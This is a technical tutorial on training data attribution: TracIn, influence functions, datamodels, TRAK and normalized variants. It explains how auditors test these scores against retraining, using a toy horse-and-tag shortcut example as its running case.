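By the end of training, an example that the model fits well has almost no gradient, even if it mattered a great deal earlier. TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, deals with this by following the query's loss through training. In its ideal form, it credits each training example with the drop in the query's loss at every step $s$ that used the example:

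$$\sum_{s:\ z_i\text{ used at }s}\big[L(z_t,\theta_s)-L(z_t,\theta_{s+1})\big].$$

These credits, summed over all the training examples, equal the total drop in the query's loss over training. Integrated gradients has the same property for input features, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes TracIn as its equivalent for training examples.

Replaying every step is impractical. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta g_i$, so it lowers the query's loss by about $\eta\,g_t\cdot g_i$. The practical version adds up this estimate over $k$ saved checkpoints:

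$$\text{TracIn}(z_i,z_t)=\sum_{c=1}^{k}\eta_c\;g_t(\theta_c)\cdot g_i(\theta_c).$$

TracIn's checkpoint-based score assumes that training visited each example once and kept the step size constant between checkpoints. Training also updates on batches of examples, so TracIn has to divide each batch's effect among its members. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate.

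The toy model shows why early checkpoints matter. Before training, with both weights at zero and the query labelled 1, the gradient dot products are 4 for both A and B, so training on A moves the model towards recognizing the untagged horse as much as training on B does. As training proceeds, the tag comes to account for much of the model's fit to A, and A's gradient shrinks. After training, the dot products are 0.091 for A and 0.907 for B. An auditor who had only the final weights would conclude that A never mattered much.

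Garima and colleagues recommend using checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because the loss fluctuates at the very beginning of training and the gradients are tiny after convergence. The choice of checkpoint can change which examples TracIn finds. When they used it to look for wrong labels in CIFAR-10, an early checkpoint turned up more deer and frogs and a later one turned up more trucks, probably because the model learned those classes at different times.

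Examples with positive scores are called "proponents", and those with negative scores "opponents". One query was an encyclopaedia entry about Manuel Azaña, a Spanish prime minister and president, which the model correctly classified as an office holder. The top opponents were entries labelled "artist": a Polish poet and an American pop singer who were both also politicians, and an Irish musician whose father was a politician. The opponents showed where the training data linked the two classes, even though the prediction was correct.

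The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that TracIn treats the training set as fixed, while the earlier methods in the survey define influence through changes to the training set. TracIn therefore doesn't measure what would happen without an example. This difference matters when the data contains duplicates. Removing one of two identical images may change nothing, because the model can learn the same thing from the other, but TracIn assigns influence to both. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) points out that the scores can also be added over a whole dataset. This helps an auditor who suspects a source rather than a particular example.

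### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how a prediction would change if training had given one example slightly more weight. Let $\hat\theta$ minimize the average training loss $R$. Adding $\varepsilon L(z_i,\theta)$ to that loss moves the minimum to some new point $\theta_\varepsilon$, and the derivation finds out how far:

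1. At the new minimum the total gradient is zero, so $\nabla R(\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon g_i\approx 0$.
2. Close to the old minimum, $\nabla R(\theta_\varepsilon)\approx H(\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
3. Combining the two gives $\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}g_i$.
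4. Multiplying by the query's gradient converts the change in weights into a change in the query's loss:

$$\frac{dL(z_t,\theta_\varepsilon)}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=-\,g_t^\top H^{-1}g_i .$$

Removing an example means setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$, so the query's loss should rise by about $\tfrac1n\,g_t^\top H^{-1}g_i$. Koh and Liang's formula is negative for helpful examples, but many later papers drop the minus sign, so interpreting a program's output requires knowing which convention it uses. Below, a positive score means the example helped.

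The factor $H^{-1}$ accounts for the rest of the training set. Where the loss curves steeply, the other examples constrain the weights and one example can't move them far, but in a flat direction one example can have a large effect. Without $H^{-1}$, the score is the gradient dot product.

Koh and Liang show the effect of $H^{-1}$ on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative either. Leaving out $H^{-1}$ therefore makes every training 7 look helpful for recognizing another 7. With $H^{-1}$ included, many of the 7s are harmful, because the model treats them as very different from the query.

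The derivation requires a smooth, strictly convex loss (one with a single lowest point) and training that reached that point. Deep networks satisfy neither condition. Koh and Liang work around this by approximating the loss near the trained weights with a convex function. The resulting estimates need to be tested against actual retraining.

It is also unclear how much the curvature contributes in practice. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) found that leaving out the Hessian hardly changed how influence functions ranked training examples for BERT. In *Traceprop*, Nautival (2026) found that a curvature correction raised the correlation with retraining results from about 0.59 to 0.64 on a small transformer. Both findings are consistent with curvature giving a modest improvement. The tools that Nautival describes as dominant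 mostly start from dot products of compressed gradients, and the stronger ones add a curvature correction.

### Datamodels and TRAK

The most direct approach is to retrain the model many times and see what happens. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, train models on random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data and record each model's output $f(x_t;S_j)$ on the query. They then fit a linear model that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset:

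$$\min_\beta\ \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\beta\cdot\mathbf 1_{S_j}-f(x_t;S_j)\big)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1 .$$

The vector $\mathbf 1_{S_j}$ has a 1 for each training example in the subset and a 0 for the rest. Each coefficient $\beta_i$ is the score of one training example. The penalty sets most coefficients to zero, on the assumption that only a few examples matter for each query. The output is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, which carries more information than whether the answer was right.

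Datamodels assume that the effects of examples add up, but they don't require gradients or a convex loss. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models on random halves of the data. The same models can be reused for every query, so a second query takes far less compute than the first. The researchers found that for about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images (0.4% of the set) was enough to make the prediction wrong.

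A datamodel describes what a training procedure tends to produce, and the model under audit may differ from that average. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) attributes datamodels' poor results on ambiguous queries to this difference, since separately trained models often disagree on such queries. Averaging over thousands of other runs could also hide a fault that arose by chance in one training run.

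TRAK aims for similar predictions from only a handful of trained models. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, start from logistic regression, where there is already a good estimate of how removing example $i$ would change the score of a query:

$$f(x_t;S)-f(x_t;S\setminus i)\approx\frac{x_t^\top(X^\top RX)^{-1}x_i}{1-\ell_i}\;y_i(1-p_i).$$

In this formula, $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives the correct label $y_i$ (1 or −1), and $R$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $p_i(1-p_i)$. The leverage $\ell_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top(X^\top RX)^{-1}x_i$ measures how much the fit at example $i$ depends on that example alone.

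To apply this to a deep network, TRAK treats the network as approximately linear in its weights:

1. For each example, compute the gradient of the log-odds of the correct label with respect to the weights.
2. Compress the gradient with a random projection to a much shorter vector $\phi_i$.
3. Treat these vectors as the inputs of a logistic regression. The score, which leaves out $R$ and the leverage correction, is $\phi_t^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$, where $\Phi$ has one vector per row.
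4. Average over several trained models.

The matrix $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$ has the same role as $H^{-1}$ in an influence function. TRAK's main assumption is that the linear approximation is good enough near the trained weights.

### The toy model's scores, and where the labels enter

The table lists the two toy examples' scores for the query, the untagged horse, which is labelled 1. The influence function and the retraining row both show how much the horse score drops when an example is removed.

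| Method | A | B | Where the training label enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, minus squared distance | −9 | −4 | Nowhere |
| Nearest neighbours, cosine | 0.316 | −1 | Nowhere |
| Representer points | 0.048 | 0.476 | The weight $\alpha_i$ |
| Gradient dot product, final weights | 0.091 | 0.907 | The loss gradient |
| Gradient cosine, final weights | 0.316 | 1 | The loss gradient |
| Influence function | 0.002 | 0.227 | The loss gradient |
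| Datamodel on all four subsets, no penalty | 0.057 | 0.466 | Through retraining |
| Actual retraining without the example | 0.024 | 0.433 | Through retraining |

Nearest neighbours gives opposite results depending on the measure. B is closer by distance, but as far away as possible by cosine. Neither measure uses B's label, "not a horse", so neither can show that being unlike B is evidence for a horse. Every method that uses the labels ranks B first, as retraining does.

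The influence function ranks the two training examples correctly but underestimates the effect of removing A by a factor of ten. A is the only example with a tag, so removing it changes the curvature that the estimate treats as fixed. A's leverage is 0.905, and dividing the estimate by $1-0.905$ gives the correct 0.024. The error is this large partly because there are only two training examples, but a rare example in a large dataset can also have high leverage.

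### Why the same outliers keep coming up

An auditor who runs influence functions on many queries will often get nearly the same list each time, full of odd images and wrong labels. The reason is visible in the dot product:

$$g_t\cdot g_i=\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_i\rVert\,\cos(g_t,g_i).$$

The length $\lVert g_i\rVert$ doesn't depend on the query, and it grows with how badly the model fits the training example. In logistic regression, it is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives the example's label. Suppose the model gives an ordinary image's label a probability of 0.98 and a mislabelled image's label 0.05. If the inputs are equally long, the mislabelled image's gradient is about 48 times as long (0.95/0.02). The mislabelled image can outrank the ordinary one even if its cosine with the query is only 0.02 and the ordinary image's is 0.9. The factor $H^{-1}$ doesn't remove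 this effect.

Hanawa and colleagues found that very few CIFAR-10 training images had extremely large gradients, but influence functions and the gradient dot product picked these images almost exclusively, whatever the class of the query. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) listed the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The 50,000 entries included only 4,869 different images. The model gave these images' labels an average probability of just 0.511.

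Another experiment trained a network to guess the language of a surname. For "Vasyukov", which the network correctly called Russian, the most influential training examples included "Tokovoi", "Nasikan" and "Bakai", all Russian names that it misclassified as Japanese. Their influence makes sense, since each one still pushes the network towards answering "Russian" more often, but they do very little to explain this particular prediction.

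Outliers at the top of the list may have a large effect on the model, and they are what an auditor wants when searching for wrong labels. But the same weighting can be harmful when the auditor is searching for shortcuts. A shortcut makes its training examples easy to fit, so their gradients are small. In the toy model, the tagged example A has an absolute residual of only 0.048, compared with 0.476 for B. A method that favours badly fitted examples may therefore rank the examples that taught the shortcut low.

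### Normalizing the scores

RelatIF changes the question to which training example affects the query most for a given amount of change to the model overall. Barshan and colleagues define two versions:

$$\frac{g_t^\top H^{-1}g_i}{\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{g_t^\top H^{-1}g_i}{\sqrt{g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i}} .$$

Dividing by $\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert$ holds the size of the weight change fixed, while the version with the square root holds the expected squared change in the loss fixed. With either version, doubling the length of an example's gradient no longer changes its score.

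In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the number of different images on the lists rose from 4,869 to about 26,400, and their average probability rose to above 0.9. For "Vasyukov", the top names became "Gasyukov", "Tsayukov" and others ending in "kov", which at least suggests which features of the name the network used.

When influence scores are normalized, as in RelatIF, the top-ranked training examples still affect the query's loss nearly as much. Barshan and colleagues chose 100 test images of handwritten digits, removed the top-ranked training example for each, and retrained a linear classifier. The query's loss rose by an average of 0.0106 with influence functions and about 0.0085 with RelatIF, a difference within the margin of error. The weights changed only about a tenth as much with RelatIF. Removing the nearest neighbour raised the loss by 0.0048, so similarity predicted an example's effect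 less well than either score did.

In experiments with BERT, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that the gradient cosine, which doesn't require a Hessian, ranked examples much like RelatIF, while the gradient dot product ranked them much like influence functions. For that model, normalizing mattered more than including curvature.

Normalizing can also hide an outlier that the auditor needs to see. If the query itself is strange, a similarly strange training example may be the best explanation for it. Nematov and colleagues designed AIDE to keep such cases. It starts from ordinary influence scores and then works as follows:

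1. Keep only the training examples with extreme scores, positive or negative.
2. Divide them into four groups, by whether they support or oppose the prediction and whether their label matches the query's.
3. From each group, choose a small set $E$ that maximizes

$$\sum_{i\in E}\big(a\,|I_i|+b\cos(h_i,h_t)\big)+c\,D(E),$$

where $I_i$ is the influence score and $D(E)$ is higher when the chosen examples differ from one another. An outlier can still appear, but it helps if it resembles the query.

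The four groups can help expose a shortcut. Suppose a model misclassifies a husky as a wolf because of snow in the background. Supporting examples labelled "wolf" should then tend to show snow, while those labelled "husky" should not, since they support the answer by contrast. An auditor can compare the two groups to see which feature separates them, which is easier than finding a pattern in one list.

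AIDE's weights are a matter of judgment. Nematov and colleagues chose $a=0.2$ and $b=0.8$, which weights similarity heavily and makes the method partly a nearest-neighbour search among influential examples. The resulting list is easier to understand, but it is not better evidence of what caused the prediction. A sensible compromise is to collect the outliers that recur across many queries, inspect them once, and use normalized scores for individual predictions.

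### The answer depends on the query

The toy model can also be explained through its features. For the untagged horse at (1, 0), gradient times input gives the object a score of 0.524 and the tag a score of 0.143 × 0 = 0. The tag's score is correct because there is no tag in the picture. But an auditor who looked only at untagged horses would not learn that the model uses tags.

The example view does contain a trace of the tag. Since the weights are a sum over training examples, the score splits exactly into shares:

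$$w\cdot x_t=\sum_i x_t^\top(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}x_i\,y_i .$$

Bacha and George use the same formula to motivate their hybrid method. For this query, A contributes 0.048 and B contributes 0.476, which happen to equal the representer values. Although A is the only horse in the training data, it supplies less than a tenth of the score for a horse.

If we remove the tag from A and retrain, the weights become (0.667, 0), and A contributes 0.333, the same as B. With the tag present, the model could fit A's label largely through the tag, so it learned less about the object from A.

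That clue is easy to miss because it is a lower-than-expected score, and most software shows the highest scores. Even an auditor who notices it has to look at A and guess that the tag is responsible, because the score applies to the whole example.

When A itself is the query, the feature view is much more useful than the example view. The total score is 0.952, of which the object contributes 0.524 and the tag 0.429. The example view assigns 0.905 to A and 0.048 to B, which mostly shows that A explains its own prediction. Representer points assign 0.476 to each example. Both splits between A and B are exact, but the example view follows the effect of each training label, while representer points combine similarity with the remaining error.

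Both kinds of explanation reveal the problem on a third query, (0, 3), which has a tag but no object. The model scores it 0.429, all from the tag. The example-based explanation gives A 0.857 and B −0.429, which points to the tagged training photograph as the source. An auditor who suspects a cue should therefore run both kinds of explanation on inputs with the cue, without it, and, where possible, with the cue alone.

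## Testing the scores before relying on them

With two training examples, two extra training runs are enough to measure the true effect of each. An auditor can't retrain the model for each of a million examples, but she can for a sample. This check is worthwhile because a list of training examples tends to look reasonable whichever method produced it.

### Removing examples and retraining

Leave-one-out retraining removes training example $i$, trains the model again and records how much the output on the query changes:

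$$\text{LOO}(i)=f(x_t;S)-f(x_t;S\setminus i).$$

The auditor repeats this for a few dozen examples and correlates the changes with the method's scores. Pearson correlation compares the values, while Spearman correlation compares only their ranks. Ranks are usually enough, since most auditors read only the top of the list.

Retraining can start from the original random weights (a cold start) or from the finished model's weights (a warm start). A warm start takes much less compute, but the two methods can produce different results.

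On a large dataset, noise can hide the effect of one example. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tried the test on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. For each of two queries, they took the 50 images with the highest influence scores, removed them one at a time and retrained briefly from a warm start. The correlations were below 0.15. But when they gave the original model the same extra training without removing any images, the loss on one of the queries fell by 0.679. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of a single image. An auditor should therefore first retrain on the full dataset to see how much the output changes when nothing is removed.

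Removing a group has a larger effect. The auditor removes the $k$ top-ranked examples, retrains, and compares the change with the effect of removing $k$ random ones. Without the random group, she can't tell whether the chosen examples mattered or the model just had less data. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) also remove the bottom-ranked group, which should matter least, and keep the number of training updates fixed so that a smaller dataset doesn't mean less training.

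### The linear datamodeling score

A group test checks only the ends of a ranking. The linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues used to evaluate TRAK, checks whether the scores predict the effect of many different changes to the dataset. The auditor draws random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$, trains a model on each, and predicts each model's output by adding up the scores $s_i$ of the examples it contains. The result is the Spearman correlation between outputs and predictions:

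$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\big\{f(x_t;S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^m,\ \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}s_i\Big\}_{j=1}^m\Big).$$

The toy model has four possible subsets. The query is again the untagged horse.

| Training subset | Horse score after retraining | Sum of influence scores | Sum of cosine similarities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0.091 | 0.002 | 0.316 |
| B only | 0.500 | 0.227 | −1 |
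| A and B | 0.524 | 0.229 | −0.684 |

The influence sums put the four subsets in the right order, so influence functions score 1. The cosine sums place every subset two ranks away from its correct position. With rank differences $d_j$, that gives

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times16}{4\times15}=-0.6 .$$

Influence functions get a perfect linear datamodeling score here even though they underestimate the effect of removing A by a factor of ten, because the score only measures whether the predictions are in the right order. An auditor who wants to know how much an output will change also needs to look at the predicted values.

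The subsets usually have one fixed size, such as half of the training data. The same retrained models can test any number of methods on any number of queries, so the retraining needs to be done only once. But a random half of the data leaves out thousands of examples at once, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a method's top five examples are the right ones.

### Three cheaper tests

Hanawa and colleagues propose three tests that don't involve removing chosen examples and retraining the model. They describe the tests as minimal requirements, so failing one counts against a method, but passing all three proves little.

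The model randomization test adapts the weight randomization test for saliency maps. It ranks the training examples once with the trained model and once with a randomly initialized one. If the two rankings are similar, the scores don't depend on what the model learned.

The identical class test requires the top-ranked training example to have the class that the model predicted for the query. Hanawa and colleagues argue that users will stop trusting a model if the explanation for a "cat" prediction is a picture of a dog.

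The identical subclass test is more demanding. The tester randomly merges the original classes into two new ones, so that cats and lorries might both become "class 1", and trains a model on the merged labels. When the model classifies a cat correctly, the top-ranked training example should still be a cat. A method can't pass just by matching labels, because the merged labels don't distinguish cats from lorries. Hanawa and colleagues checked that their models still represented the original classes internally, since no method could pass otherwise.

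They ran the tests on two image, two text and two tabular datasets, with 500 queries in each of ten repetitions. The table gives average success rates for the main measures.

| Measure | Passed model randomization | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw input | No | 62% | 64% |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | Yes | 88% | 63% |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Yes | 89% | 64% |
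| Cosine, all hidden layers | No | 87% | 74% |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | No | 58% | 28% |
| Influence function | Yes | 37% | 31% |
| RelatIF | Yes | 78% | 66% |
| Gradient dot product | Yes | 70% | 40% |
| Gradient cosine | Yes | 99.6% | 75% |

*Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) points out that with $C$ equally common classes, random scores would pass either class test $1/C$ of the time. That is 10% for CIFAR-10. Gradient cosine did best overall, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. Influence functions and gradient dot products did badly because of outliers with large gradients.

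Gradient cosine's residual factor helps it on the class test, but that factor alone did no better than chance on the subclass test, so the rest of the gradient must matter too. Scores computed from raw inputs don't use the model at all, yet they did as well on the subclass test as scores computed from the last hidden layer. This is a good reason to run the randomization test alongside the subclass test.

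The class test can also reject a correct answer. In the toy model, the query is a horse. Cosine similarity picks A, which is also a horse, and passes. The influence function picks B, which is not a horse, and fails, although removing B lowers the horse score 18 times as much as removing A. The class test measures whether an explanation will seem sensible to a user, so it can reject the surprising examples that an audit often needs.

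An auditor could adapt the subclass test to a suspected shortcut. Suppose she knows which hospital each radiograph came from, but the model was never given that label. She can check how often the top-ranked training image comes from the query's hospital. A high rate would show that the method can detect differences between hospitals. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the model itself might ignore the hospital.

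### Are influence functions fragile?

For a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights, influence functions predict the results of leave-one-out retraining well. Basu and colleagues tested how far this extends to deep networks. They began with a tiny network trained on measurements of iris flowers, whose curvature they could compute exactly. The Spearman correlation between the predictions and the retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and 0.508 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. Since the curvature was exact, a poor estimate of $H^{-1}$ can't have caused the decline. They attribute it partly to sharper curvature in deeper networks, which makes a straight-line approximation less accurate.

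For the highest-loss query on handwritten digits, the Spearman correlation was 0.87 for a convolutional network with 2,600 parameters, but only 0.22 for the 50-layer ResNet-50. The pattern was less clear on CIFAR-10, where ResNet-50 reached 0.36 and some of the deep networks had higher correlations without weight decay than with it.

On the small convolutional network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the query, so a method that passes on one query may fail on another. The estimates were accurate only for the most influential training examples, and agreement with retraining was much worse for examples further down the ranking. Both findings matter whatever the architecture.

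Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, reply that influence functions are fairly accurate estimates of something other than leave-one-out retraining. They split the disagreement into five parts:

1. The warm-start gap. An influence function describes what happens near the finished weights, but a network retrained from scratch can end up somewhere else.
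2. The proximity gap. The curvature matrix of a deep network often has no inverse, so software adds a small number $\lambda$ to its diagonal. This step, called damping, has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the current weights.
3. The non-convergence gap. Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so further training changes the model even if nobody removes any data.
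4. Linearization error, from treating a curved response as a straight line.
5. Solver error, from approximating the product of the inverse curvature and a gradient.

In every model they examined, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps outweighed the linearization and solver errors. Bae and colleagues therefore define a target that excludes those three gaps, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If $\hat\theta$ are the finished weights and $z_k$ is the example to remove, the PBRF gives the weights

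$$\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i}D_i\big(f_\theta(x_i),f_{\hat\theta}(x_i)\big)-\varepsilon L(z_k,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2,\qquad \varepsilon=\frac1n .$$

The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the model's output on training example $i$ has moved from its original value. For squared error, it is the squared difference between the new and original outputs. The middle term raises the loss on $z_k$, and the last term keeps the weights close to $\hat\theta$. The divergence and the last term are both zero at $\hat\theta$ and never negative, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, so $\hat\theta$ is a minimum when $\varepsilon=0$ even if training stopped early.

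Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with all three targets on five image networks trained on handwritten digits. The estimates' Pearson correlation ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 with cold-start retraining, from −0.28 to 0.51 with warm-start retraining, and from 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF, though one network's Spearman correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the PBRF to explain what influence functions estimate in large models.

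The two papers disagree on some findings. Basu and colleagues found that cold and warm starts gave similar results, but Bae and colleagues did not. Bae and colleagues also found no strong relationship with depth, and their linearization error shrank as networks became wider. Some of the disagreement may come from the examples chosen for the tests. Basu and colleagues mostly removed the examples with the highest influence scores, while Bae and colleagues removed random ones. Most random examples have very little effect, so the low correlations with retraining may partly reflect noise.

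Bae and colleagues explain the mismatch convincingly, but whether their explanation helps an auditor depends on her question. The PBRF describes how the finished model would change if someone pushed it to fit one example worse while keeping its other predictions largely the same. This can still reveal a wrong label. But if she asks whether the model would have learned to use a hospital tag had certain radiographs been left out of training, she is asking about retraining, and a good match to the PBRF doesn't answer that. Linearization error also rose sharply as Bae and colleagues removed more examples, which is a reason for caution when adding up influence scores over a large group.

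### Errors in following a training run

Methods that follow the whole course of training, such as TracIn, don't assume that training reached a minimum, but they have other sources of error. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured these errors. For ground truth, they left an example out of one training step, replayed all the later steps, and recorded the change in the final loss. This test is narrower than leave-one-out retraining, because an example that the model saw several times would still be present in the other steps.

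The largest avoidable error came from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Existing methods assume plain stochastic gradient descent, in which each step is proportional to the current gradient. Most modern models use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each weight. Removing one example therefore affects these averages as well as the weights. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the estimate that follows AdamW's actual updates. On the language model GPT-2, this raised the Spearman correlation with the ground truth from 0.372 to 0.734 at the highest learning rate they tried. (The learning rate sets the size of each training step.)

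The correction is not always enough. For Llama 3.2 1B, the corrected estimate reached 0.665 at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ but only 0.276 at $6\times10^{-6}$. Large steps make each straight-line approximation less accurate, and the errors build up over the rest of training. Scores are therefore more reliable for examples seen late in training than for those seen at the beginning, which is a problem for an auditor if the model picked up the fault early. Deng and colleagues also derive a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. On two small image networks, its estimates had a Spearman correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true error, so it might help an auditor decide which scores to distrust.

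Their analysis does not cover MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025 and describe as near-optimal. MAGIC differentiates through the entire training run to find how the final output changes with the weight of each example. Because the result is still a derivative, it describes the effect of a small change in weight more directly than the effect of removing a large group.

### What the tests on language models measured

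*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports the most discouraging results for influence functions. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on small datasets with known categories, and checked whether the top-ranked training example belonged to the query's category. The categories were five emotions in one dataset, ten ways of rewriting a sentence in another, and ten kinds of arithmetic problem in a third. They compared four methods: two versions of influence functions, the gradient dot product, and the similarity of internal representations.

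On Llama 2, the three gradient-based methods found the right emotion for 27% to 33% of queries, and representation similarity found it for 88.5%. On the rewriting task, the gradient-based methods scored 14% to 39%, and representation similarity scored 100%. On arithmetic, every method scored at least 98%. Representation similarity also did better at finding harmful training examples and planted triggers.

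This is the identical class test on a larger model, and it has the same weakness. Examples from one category usually have similar representations, so the test favours methods that select by similarity. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on the examples each method selected, and the examples chosen by similarity produced better models on the emotion and rewriting tasks. This second test does involve training, but it shows which examples teach a task well and doesn't establish which ones caused a particular output.

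Their explanations for the poor results are only partly persuasive. One is that damping makes the inverse curvature nearly a multiple of the identity matrix, which reduces influence functions to gradient dot products. The two methods did give similar results in their experiments, but the mathematical argument assumes that the curvature matrix is close to zero in most directions, and the gradients of the training examples tend to lie in the directions where it is not. Another explanation is that the size of a weight change is a poor guide to behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful data and on harmless data moved its weights by the same distance, but only the harmful data made it comply with harmful requests. However, an influence function measures the part of the weight change that affects the query, not the total distance.

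In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), three of the same researchers argue that methods often disagree because they estimate different things. A score has a definite meaning only after someone specifies three things: the behaviour to measure, the change to the training data, and the way the model responds to that change. They call this a counterfactual specification.

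To separate this from approximation error, they used a linear classifier on pictures of clothing, for which they could compute the effects exactly. They compared rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Ranking examples by their effect on the query's loss and by their effect on the logit of the query's class gave $\tau=0.408$. The rankings from removing an example and from giving it much more weight were fairly similar ($\tau=0.771$). The way the model responds mattered most, as the ranking from taking one gradient step on an example was almost unrelated to the ranking from re-optimizing the whole model with slightly more weight on it ($\tau=0.043$).

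The choice of behaviour also made a large difference for the language model Qwen3 8B. The researchers fine-tuned it on 5,000 science questions with written explanations. In 500 examples they replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, and in another 500 they replaced the explanation with one from a different question. They then measured how well each method ranked the corrupted examples first. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.1. Gradient-based methods scored between 0.64 and 0.94 at finding wrong answers when they measured the answer's logit or its lead over the other choices, but at most 0.13 when they measured the loss on the explanation. The explanation loss worked better for finding wrong explanations. Gradient similarity scored 0.596 with it and 0.242 with the answer's lead.

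Representation similarity, which had done well in 2024, scored 0.1 on both kinds of corruption. A question with a wrong answer looks almost the same as one with a right answer, so similarity is a poor way to tell them apart. When the researchers combined it with information about the training loss and the behaviour of interest, the score for wrong answers rose to 0.984. Similarity seems to work well when the responsible examples look different from the rest of the data, and badly when only their labels or answers are wrong.

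An auditor should therefore write down the three choices before running anything, then test the score against retraining that follows the same choices. If the complaint is that a chatbot gives a wrong answer, she should measure that answer rather than the average loss over a 200-token response.

### Plausible examples and influential ones

Bouadi and colleagues tested whether a method that retrieves the right kind of example also retrieves the ones that matter. They studied a tabular foundation model, which learns from many small prediction tasks and then makes predictions on new tables. All of its training tasks are synthetic, and the program that generates them records how it made each one, including whether it planted a shortcut. They generated 5,000 tasks, trained a small model on them and evaluated it on 22 real datasets.

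Removing the 5% of tasks with the highest influence scores lowered the average AUC on the real datasets by 0.013. Removing a random 5% lowered it by 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four runs, and removing the bottom 5% raised it by 0.003. Removing the top 10% as ranked by influence functions lowered the AUC by 0.008 more than removing a random 10%. The margin was 0.002 for TracIn and 0.001 for TRAK. For representation similarity it was −0.005, so the tasks it ranked highest mattered less than random ones. These differences are small, and those for TracIn and TRAK are probably too small to distinguish from noise.

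The order changed, with TracIn ahead, when Bouadi and colleagues looked at what kind of task each method retrieved. For a test of how the model handles shortcuts, tasks with a planted shortcut were 1.81 times as common in TracIn's top 5% as in the whole training set, and 1.60 times as common in the top 5% for influence functions. The researchers then removed only shortcut tasks. Removing the ones that influence functions ranked highest changed performance by 0.043, against 0.016 for random shortcut tasks. TracIn's choices also had a larger effect than random ones, but by a smaller margin, 0.023, so it was worse at picking out the shortcut tasks with the largest effect.

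A record of where an example came from, or a person's judgment that it looks relevant, can't replace removing the example and retraining the model. A training radiograph with the same hospital tag as the query is a plausible explanation for a prediction that relies on the tag, but it is evidence about the cause only if the prediction changes when the model trains without it.

Near-duplicates can also make a failed removal test misleading. If 500 radiographs carry the tag, removing one will hardly affect the model. The auditor can use the retrieved example to work out what the near-duplicates have in common, then find and remove every radiograph with that feature. If the model still relies on the tag after retraining, either she missed some of the tagged images or the model learned the cue from something else.

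## Finding shortcuts in image classifiers

Image classifiers are convenient for testing explanations because a researcher can add a cue to the training images and then check that the model relies on it. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2022 with two obvious cues (a hospital tag reading "MGH" and a pair of vertical stripes) and one that is easy to overlook (a blurred background).

The three tasks were sorting hand radiographs into five age groups, grading knee arthritis on a five-step scale, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. The cue appeared only in the training images of one class, which for the hands was the pre-puberty class. The models were a small six-layer network and a 50-layer ResNet, with five random starts for each kind of model.

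The comparison included only models with a very strong shortcut or almost none. A model's spurious score is the share of other images that switch to the cue's class when the cue is added. Shortcut models scored above 0.85, and clean models scored below 0.1 for every cue and every class. Real faults could easily fall in between, so the comparison tested explanations on the shortcuts they had the best chance of exposing.

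### Heatmaps mark the tag even when the model ignores it

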